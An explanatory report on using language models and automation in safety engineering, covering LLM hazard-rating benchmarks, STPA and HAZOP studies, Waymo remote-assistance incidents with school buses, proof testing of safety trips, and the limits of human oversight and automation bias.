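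Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on ratings from real car-industry projects. Their 3,000 cases all concern one malfunction, in which the motor drives the car when it should not, but differ in the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby. The models rated 1,000 of these cases, seeing three examples with the experts' answers before each one.

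GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 score for the final class, at 0.261. Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For example, if 70 of 100 cases were QM, 15 were A, 10 were B and 5 were C, a program that always answered QM would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.21, because its F1 would be 0.82 for QM and zero for the other classes. With four classes, a program that always gives the same answer cannot score above 0.25. GPT-5.5 scored barely more than that, although it classified 41.5% of the cases correctly.

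Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules scored 0.171. The nine models, each prompted in two ways, gave 18 sets of results, and the rules beat five of them overall and 13 on controllability alone.

One of the two prompting methods asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, which made the most dangerous kind of mistake much more common. Across all nine models, the share of class A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For class C, the most serious in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A carmaker that relied on such a rating would take no special measures against a hazard that experts considered serious.

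Yet the share of correct answers rose for most of the models, from 23.7% to 53.3% for one version of the Chinese model Qwen. This is probably because the models answered QM more often, which is right for many cases and badly wrong for the rest. A buyer who looked only at accuracy could easily choose the more dangerous set-up.

Other mistakes overrated the hazard. In one case, a car is slowing at 40 km/h towards a junction when the motor suddenly drives it forward, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that the driver could easily cope (C1), which gave class B. A model's rating was C3, which gave class D. The car would cover 33 metres in about three seconds at a steady 40 km/h, and in less if it sped up, so the C3 rating is not absurd. Overrating a hazard wastes money but does not leave a serious hazard untreated.

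The models also had to describe each hazard in words, and another language model compared their descriptions with the experts'. Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards better than they rate them. That is true of naming the people at risk, where most scores were close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But no model scored above 0.200 for describing the chain of events that leads to harm.

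The reference answers may be partly at fault. In one example, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model left out both the distance and the slope. It had been given the distance, but the scenario Wu and colleagues print does not mention a slope, so the model may not have been given that detail.

SAFARI covers one malfunction, and no scores for newer models seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer in TasteVal, was not among the nine models tested. Wu and colleagues used their 1,600 training cases only as a source of examples. A model trained on all of them might learn the industry's conventions and do considerably better.

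### STPA with and without experts

Unlike HAZOP, which starts from a plant's pipes and vessels, Leveson's STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the commands that control a system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst draws the system's controllers, including people, and lists the commands each can give. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. An emergency brake command that comes too late, for example, is an "unsafe control action" in STPA.

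Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT in three ways on two systems that human experts had already analysed, a car's automatic emergency brake and software that manages electricity demand. When they just asked ChatGPT to carry out an STPA, it found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of the experts'. When they led it through the method step by step without commenting on its answers, it found everything on the experts' lists and more. The results were better still when experts also examined each answer and used it to write the next question.

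Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT, used with care, "may outperform human experts". The result is promising, but the comparison was uneven because they compared ChatGPT working with experts to an analysis that other experts had finished and published earlier. A second team of people given the same extra time might also have found everything in the earlier analysis and more. ChatGPT also did nearly as well without the experts' comments, so it is unclear how much those comments added.

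Another test varied the wording of the question for 38 commands. Questions built around STPA's own categories raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with plain questions, but they produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than questions with general advice on how to respond. Users of the language model therefore faced a choice like Heino's between a more accurate list and a more complete one.

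Other researchers were less impressed by models working alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and a second analysis that looks at how everyday variations in work combine. Neither model considered the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers, which is a serious weakness in a method where each step depends on the one before.

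In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) used ChatGPT to assess the risks of powered gates, driverless transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses. After rounds of expert feedback, its answers agreed completely with existing reference assessments of all four. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The agreement may likewise reflect the expert's guidance, because an expert who keeps correcting a model can bring it to the right answer whether or not it could have found that answer itself. The study supports using ChatGPT as a fast assistant to someone who already knows the subject, which is the only role Iyenghar recommends for it.

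### Software that checks its own analysis

Expert feedback is expensive, so developers have tried to automate some of the checking too. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool in which ordinary code controls the structure of the analysis. A language model proposes the controllers and their commands. For each command, the code creates four blank entries, one for each way a command can be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording and doubtful references to standards. The tool withholds the final report until the errors are gone or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

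This stops the model from skipping an entry, but only for commands it has already listed. If the model leaves out a controller, such as a contractor who can open a valve by hand, the code creates no entries for that controller and every check can still pass.

Across a braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system, the tool listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so the longer lists could be more thorough or contain more padding.

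Tetteh and colleagues then used the tool to analyse its own design. They had drawn up 29 principles for such tools, including logging every call to the language model, and they checked how many the analysis mentioned. It mentioned 26 when the tool ran on a pair of strong Claude models and 15 when it ran on a weaker pair of OpenAI models.

These scores are weak evidence that a model can check its own analysis, because the models' instructions contained the principles and the scoring program only looked for matching words. The weaker pair mentioned six of the eight principles on record-keeping and control when its instructions omitted them, and three when its instructions listed them. A longer description of the tool, with no new components, raised that pair's score on these principles from four to eight. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent improvement in coverage from fuller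 instructions disappeared when they repeated an earlier run under stricter conditions.

The researchers' best result was an improvement in how the model wrote. They gave it 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented standards and overconfident conclusions. Detailed instructions for safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, whereas general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Such instructions should save reviewers time, but a clearly worded and properly qualified analysis can still leave out an important hazard.

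### Problems with the answer key

Most of these studies treat an expert analysis as the right answer, but experts disagree. Khastgir and colleagues point out that different groups can rate the same hazard differently, as can the same group on different days. The industry also tends to prefer lower safety classes, because higher ones make a car more expensive to develop. If this preference lowered the ratings in the projects behind SAFARI, a model that rated those hazards correctly would have lost marks.

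To reduce the disagreement, Khastgir and colleagues gave experts explicit rules for rating severity and controllability, and the ratings varied less as a result. More consistent ratings are easier to compare, but they may still be wrong, since everyone could be applying the same mistaken rule.

SAFARI's two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the answers before a senior engineer settled the rest. That figure may overstate how often experts would agree independently, because the reviewers were checking ratings from earlier workshops, and people tend to agree more when they check an existing answer than when they produce their own. Even so, disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 90% and GPT-5.5's 41.5%.

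Omissions from the answer key are a bigger problem for hazard lists than for ratings. Park, Rogers and Pasman (2018), in *Is HAZOP a Reliable Tool?*, note that catastrophes still happen at plants after HAZOP reviews. The Louisville team's 2008 worksheet did not list decomposing sugar as a hazard, so if researchers had used it as their answer key, a program that warned of that hazard would have lost marks.

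Suppose a plant has 50 real hazards and the experts' worksheet lists 35 of them. A program lists 50 items, of which 40 are real hazards, and 28 of those are also on the worksheet. Measured against the worksheet, the program's precision is 56% (28 of 50), but its true precision is 80% (40 of 50). The experts would score 100% against their own worksheet, although they found five fewer hazards than the program.

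Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking people to judge the output directly. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had people who knew a portable water-production system review a language model's analysis of it for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Reviewers can recognise a real hazard in the analysis even if no worksheet contains it, but they are less good at noticing hazards the analysis has missed.

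### What a fair contest would need

Heino describes a better procedure that AutoHAZID's developers used in the 1990s. They gave three groups of process-safety experts two analyses of sections of five real plants, one by a human team and one by the program. The experts rejected any of the team's scenarios that were not feasible and looked for equivalents of the rest in the program's output. They then judged whether each of the program's remaining scenarios was feasible and, if so, of interest. This procedure could reveal errors in either analysis. A stricter version would mix the two lists and hide which scenarios came from the program.

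The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. In the example above, the program found 28 of the team's 35 hazards, or 80%. If it finds hazards independently of the team, it has probably found about 80% of all the hazards. It found 40, so the total would be about 50. The two lists together contain 47, which leaves about three that nobody has found. In practice the true number is likely to be higher, because both sides tend to miss the same hidden hazards. The calculation can therefore suggest that a list is incomplete, but cannot show that it is complete. Faults planted by the organisers would provide a separate check.

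The scoring should give more weight to severe hazards, so that 20 trivial entries do not outweigh one runaway reaction. It should also count separately how often each side dismisses a serious hazard, as Wu and colleagues did. Both sides should analyse each plant several times, with different teams and repeated runs of the software, because a single result could be due to chance.

Besides testing the program alone and the team alone, the organisers should test a team that uses the program and another that spends the same extra time and money on more human work. Without that last group, they could not tell whether an improvement came from the software or from a second look. The team with the program should write its own list of hazards before reading the program's, because the program's list could narrow what people think of. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) develops this concern.

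The team and the software would need access to the same information, which is the hardest condition to arrange. If the team can walk round the plant and talk to operators, the software needs cameras, sensor records and operators who will answer its questions. The cost of the automated analysis should then include the cameras and the operators' time.

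## What automated safety systems still get from people

People provide automated safety systems with cameras and answers to questions. They also correct the drawings these systems rely on, choose their limits and test their valves. A long list of such contributions doesn't prove that people are indispensable, though critics of automation sometimes treat it as proof. A human safety engineer also needs accurate drawings and tested valves, and that doesn't mean the engineer can't do the job. It is more useful to ask what would happen if a particular contribution stopped.

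### The removal test

Removing one human contribution while leaving everything else in place tests how far a system depends on people. If the system stays safe, it did not depend on that contribution. If it stops safely, as a reactor does when a power cut drops its control rods, the shutdown costs money but hurts nobody. In the worst case, the system becomes dangerous while appearing to work normally.

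The effect of losing human updates depends on how long they are missing and how quickly the system's information goes out of date. Auto GCAS would probably work for years with an old terrain database because mountains hardly change, but a robotaxi's map can be wrong the morning after a road crew arrives.

| Contribution that stops | Likely effect | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to design facts and drawings | The hazard analysis misses whatever people have changed at the plant | None |
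| Updates to maps | A car that notices a mismatch can slow down or stop, but one that trusts the map may enter a closed lane | Only if the car compares the map with the road |
| Reviews of set points | Protection still suits the old process but may act too late for a new one | None until an emergency |
| Labelled examples (pictures or recordings that people have marked with the right answer) | Performance holds up in familiar scenes and slips as vehicles, signs and customs change | A slow rise in mistakes, if somebody counts them |
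| Reports of changes and near misses | Faults remain until they cause an accident | None |
| Testing and repair | Hidden failures build up | None until an emergency |
| Answers during operation | The system waits, stops or decides alone | Delays, usually within minutes |

The answers people give during operation get the most public attention, probably because their absence is so visible. Losing the contributions that nobody would miss at first is more worrying. A company that stopped correcting its drawings would save money at once and might run for years without an accident, so anyone reading its records could conclude that the corrections had never mattered.

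### Near misses around school buses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why reports of near misses matter, because the software fault behind it caused no collisions.

Waymo designs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Keeping out of a bus's way is normally sensible, but here it took priority over the more important rule to stay stopped while the arm is out.

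Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour. Crash data alone would not have revealed the problem.

Reports from outside Waymo then showed that the problem had continued. By late January 2026, the Austin, Texas, school district's bus cameras had recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles, some of them after the update (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Without the bus cameras, Waymo might have found the later failures itself, but the public would have had to rely on the company's account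 of how well the update worked.

### Testing a trip that rarely has to act

An automatic shutdown, which engineers call a trip, may go years without being needed, and its parts can fail in the meantime. Some failures are obvious, such as a broken sensor that shuts the plant down for no reason. Others, such as a valve that has seized open, have no effect until the valve needs to close. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), deals with these undetected dangerous failures. A proof test, which is a deliberate check that the trip still works, gives staff a chance to find and repair them before an emergency.

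Suppose a trip develops hidden failures at a constant rate of λ = 0.01 a year, and staff test it every T years. The probability that it has failed by time t after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. An emergency can come at any point in between, so the average chance that the trip fails when needed is about half the maximum:

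average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a formula from the functional-safety standard BS EN 61508-6 for the average probability that a safety system will fail when it is needed. The formula multiplies the rate of undetected dangerous failures by half the time between tests. At a rate of 0.01 failures a year, the probability is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 with yearly tests and 0.025 with a test every five years.

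If an emergency occurs once in ten years on average, yearly tests give 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years, while tests every five years give one in 400 years. Both rates sound reassuring for a single trip, and plants on the two schedules would look the same day to day. But across 1,000 such trips, there would be an accident every two years on average with yearly tests and about every five months with tests every five years.

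The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, although old parts may fail more often. It also assumes that repairs are quick and that every test finds every hidden failure. HSE advises that the rate of emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. This product is 0.1 with yearly tests but 0.5 with five-yearly tests, which makes the formula less accurate because it counts two emergencies during the same hidden failure as two accidents, although the first would reveal the failure. Correcting for this gives about 480 years between accidents instead of 400, while the figure for yearly tests hardly changes. Accidents are still more than four times as frequent with five-yearly tests.

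If the tests stopped altogether, the probability that the trip had failed would reach about 18% after 20 years. This is the worst result of the removal test because production would continue normally until an emergency.

Tests often fail to find every fault. HSE points out that staff cannot test some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, without destroying them. Other tests would expose workers to high pressure or toxic materials, or are impractical while the plant is running.

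Automation can help with part of this. HSE gives the example of a valve that must close in an emergency, at a plant that shuts down only every four years. The valve develops hidden failures at a rate of 0.016 a year, so its average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. A partial-stroke test moves the valve only part of the way, so the plant can keep running. The test can reveal some faults, such as a stuck valve, but not a valve that fails to close completely. Testing this way every three months cuts the average probability of failure to 0.015.

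Running partial tests more often reduces the risk very little. Even an hourly test would leave the probability of failure at 0.014, because the failures it misses, which occur at a rate of 0.007 a year, would still go unnoticed until the shutdown every four years. HSE's failure rates are illustrative, but any incomplete test has this limit. An automated controller could run the partial tests, but to reduce the remaining risk, people would have to carry out full tests more often or add pipework that lets the valve close fully without stopping the plant.

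### Advice from a distance

A safety trip can go untested for years before it is needed, but a robotaxi at a confusing junction may need human help within seconds. Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle at its request. It differs from remote driving, in which the person steers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October, so the ratio may have changed.

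When a Waymo car sends a request, an available agent gives advice, which the car's software uses or rejects. The agent then waits for the next request, which may come from a different car. Agents do not continuously watch any cars, so the ratio of 43 cars per agent does not mean that each agent watches 43 cars.

The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars need help, because the same number of agents could handle very different numbers of requests. In February, Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were always busy, 70 agents could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for about every three miles driven. If they spent most of their time waiting, the cars might go hundreds of miles between answers.

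### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a U.S. senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their agents intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo said this information was a trade secret. It also withheld its operating manuals, records of individual incidents and the ratio of agents to vehicles, although anyone can estimate the ratio from the staffing figures it published the same day. May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers were not comparable and could mislead. That concern is reasonable, since one company might count every question a car sends and another only those that change its route. But it is a weak reason for secrecy, because regulators could set a common definition.

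The companies were more open about what their agents may do. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the company's driverless trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Aurora is therefore claiming that its trucks pass the removal test by stopping safely. Tesla described the most human control, since its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

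Some of the replies suggest that dependence on agents is falling. Waymo said, without giving figures, that requests per mile had dropped and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because its cars had become better at going around them. That probably reflects a real improvement, but Motional gave only shares, so the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

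Markey's office also objected that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Messages to or from them typically take 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such delays matter much less for advice to a stationary car, because an agent takes seconds to study the scene. Unfamiliarity with American road rules seems a more serious concern, although Waymo says it trains its agents on local rules.

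### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case where the advice was wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

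Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

The Waymo had already stopped correctly, but its software's confidence was evidently too low to keep the car there without input from a person. Whether the car followed the law therefore depended on a fact that the system got from that person.

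The person was also the weak point. If the connection to Michigan had failed that morning, the car could have been safer without human input, because it might have waited until the bus put its stop arms away. But it might also have driven on by itself, as other Waymo cars had done in the autumn.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office sees the Austin case as a reason to doubt those assurances. This safeguard probably works better when the car's sensors can detect a clear conflict with the advice. Waymo's reply describes a car that delayed following an agent's suggested path because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter it. In Austin, the car had asked for a fact that its software could not determine, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

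A safer design might let the car accept "yes" immediately but require a second agent to confirm "no", because wrongly driving on could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily would delay the trip by a minute.

The preliminary report does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and the bus's arms were still out after the answer arrived.

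Every human-driven car whose movements the report describes also passed the bus. Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo may well be right, but a fair comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

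### When many cars ask at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco came close to being a real test of removing human help from an automated system. It affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. But a surge of requests to agents created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo then paused its service.

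A shared pool of agents works well when cars need help at different times. If each of 3,000 cars needs a 30-second answer once an hour, 25 agents are busy on average. If a power cut means 1,000 of the cars need an answer every five minutes, those cars alone require 100 agents, and the queue keeps growing if only 70 are on duty.

This was a common-cause failure, because the same event disabled the signals and overloaded the people who were supposed to help when signals failed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

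The outage also shows that stopping is not always safe. One stationary car may do little harm, but a street full of them can hold up an ambulance. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be hard to resolve if remote assistance treats each car separately. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Limiting how long a waiting car may block a lane would probably be more useful than requiring a fixed number of remote agents, because it would also reward companies whose cars need less help.

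### Which contributions machines could take over

Waymo responded to the outage by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, it replaced some human answers with data. Data could replace other human contributions too, so automated systems may not always depend on people for everything in the table.

Agents' answers during operation may be among the first human contributions that automated systems stop needing. Recognising that a bus has its lights on and its stop arm out mainly takes perception, and software may soon do it more reliably than a hurried agent. Motional says that paths its agents have reviewed can become training data, so each answer can reduce the need for later ones. But software that misreads one bus could misread similar buses across the whole fleet, while agents tend to make different mistakes from one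 another.

Machines could also report directly to one another. A school bus might broadcast a signal whenever its stop arm is out, which would have made the question in Austin unnecessary. The removal test would also apply to the transmitter. A broken transmitter would leave cars no worse off than they are today if they treated the signal only as an additional reason to stop, but it would make them dangerous, with no sign of a fault, if they treated the absence of a signal as permission to pass.

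At a chemical plant, sensors and inspection robots could find stuck valves and forgotten hoses, and robots may eventually carry out full proof tests and repairs.

Sensors and robots also fail, so each one needs testing too. Two devices of different design can check each other, so a person does not always have to do the final check. The remaining danger is a fault that affects both, such as a wrong drawing that both use for comparison.

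Road closures are harder to automate completely. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 would let public officials issue "geofence notices" to keep driverless vehicles out of dangerous areas (Truck News, *Bill would task NHTSA with creating safety standards for AVs*). The bill followed incidents in which driverless vehicles delayed emergency crews and drove through construction zones (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). A notice could reach every car at once, so each car wouldn't have to contact an agent. But an official would still have to know about the danger and send the notice, so the cars would depend on public officials instead of company staff.

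### What would still have to come from people

Some of the information a safety system needs exists only in people's plans. If an operator intends to connect a hose tonight, for example, a robot cannot detect the connection until it has been made. Software might predict some of these changes from past behaviour, but people have to report the rest.

This dependence lasts only as long as people keep changing the place where the system operates. If machines did all the work at a plant and recorded it, the plant would have few unrecorded hoses. City streets will not become like that, because they exist for people to use, and people will keep holding parades and closing lanes.

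People also have to set priorities that no sensor can measure. The law already requires a car to stay stopped for a school bus, even if it blocks the bus, so software could look up that rule. It is less clear how long a car should hold up traffic while its software gathers information to reduce uncertainty. More data can show the consequences of each choice, but the answer also depends on how much risk is acceptable.

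Finally, a system cannot report a fault it cannot detect, so it needs evidence from an independent source. That source can be a machine, as the Austin bus cameras were. The cameras were useful partly because the school district owned them and had no stake in showing that Waymo's update had worked.

But evidence improves safety only if someone can act on it. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused.

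## Whether human oversight can do what is asked of it

Companies often answer doubts about an automated system by promising human oversight, which means that people check the system and have the power to correct or stop it. How well this works depends on what those people can notice, how much time they have and whether they could still do the work themselves.

### Four kinds of oversight

The requirements for human oversight depend on whether a person approves each action before the system takes it, watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong, audits its record afterwards, or holds the power to shut it down.

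| Kind of oversight | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to think about every case | Facts about the case that do not come only from the system's own recommendation | The ability to make the decision unaided |
| Watching and stepping in | Enough to notice, understand and act before the harm happens | A signal that separates dangerous behaviour from merely unusual behaviour | The ability to take over, usually when conditions are bad |
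| Auditing afterwards | Days or weeks, during which harm may continue | Full records of what the system did and what followed | Statistics and knowledge of the work |
| Holding the power to shut down | Seconds or minutes, depending on the danger | A reliable sign that something is wrong | Little technical skill, but a willingness to accept the cost of stopping |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human approval, though it sounds like the strictest control, turns into rubber-stamping when cases arrive faster than people can think about them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that rubber-stamping is not oversight, and that someone who properly watches a system without approving each decision may oversee it better.

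People cannot watch for a danger they do not know about. Software forced two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into fatal dives, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) point out in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that the pilots did not know the software existed.

Some faults are invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked its record over 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, which a doctor at the bedside could not have worked out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that developers look for such problems across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system.

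Shutting a system down takes the least skill of any oversight task, but it can take courage. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A manager who can shut a system down may still fail the last condition if their bonus depends on production.

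### Bainbridge's impossible task

Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as today's default, and many expected to move later to having people monitor the system instead. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this can go wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

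1. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator.
2. The company keeps the operator to check the controller and to take over if it fails.
3. To check its decisions as they happen, the operator would have to make them as quickly and as well as the controller, which the operator cannot do.
4. To take over, the operator needs practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the process, and someone who only watches loses both.
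5. To notice a rare fault, the operator must keep looking at a display on which almost nothing happens, and even highly motivated people cannot do this for more than about half an hour.
6. The operator therefore has an impossible task.

Bainbridge supports the point about skill with studies of process operators, which found that experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching an automated process may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already broken, which takes more skill than normal running.

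Operators need time to build an up-to-date picture of what a plant is doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who must step in within a minute doesn't have that time. An automatic controller can also compensate for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

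Companies have tried to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present. The managers presumably saw this as indiscipline, but it would have kept the operators in practice.

The step about checking decisions is the weakest in the argument. A person can sometimes catch a mistake without being better at the whole job, because checking an answer may be easier than finding it. The person may also know something the controller has no data on, such as that someone connected a hose an hour ago. The point about attention is much harder to rebut, but it applies to watching a system, not to auditing it or approving a few important decisions.

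### Whether skills fade

The usual example of fading skill is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its automatic flight system handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of lost skill. But in the passage it quotes from the accident report, investigators blame the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude. This suggests that the crew had never acquired the skill, which is a simpler problem to remedy than losing it.

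Colonoscopy provides more direct evidence. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at four Polish centres that introduced this software. They compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Differences between the two groups of patients could account for some of the fall.

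A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

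This weakens the Polish finding but does not refute it. The margin of error is consistent with a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. The software also had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act expects overseers to stay alert to this bias.

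In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists gave 50 mammograms a standard score for how suspicious each looked, after seeing a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can badly mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because products in clinical use make far fewer mistakes and nobody's health depended on the scores.

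People can also take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, but the result matters for safety work because the most dangerous hazard may be one that the software fails to list.

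Training seems to offer limited protection against faulty AI advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given faulty advice by a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public did, so susceptibility seems to vary between groups.

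The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An approval screen with a single button for "accept" and a long form for "reject" would therefore be a poor safeguard.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefits of AI assistance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment, while AI assistance improved performance overall. In a Swedish trial with over 105,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Reading workload was also 44% lower with AI.

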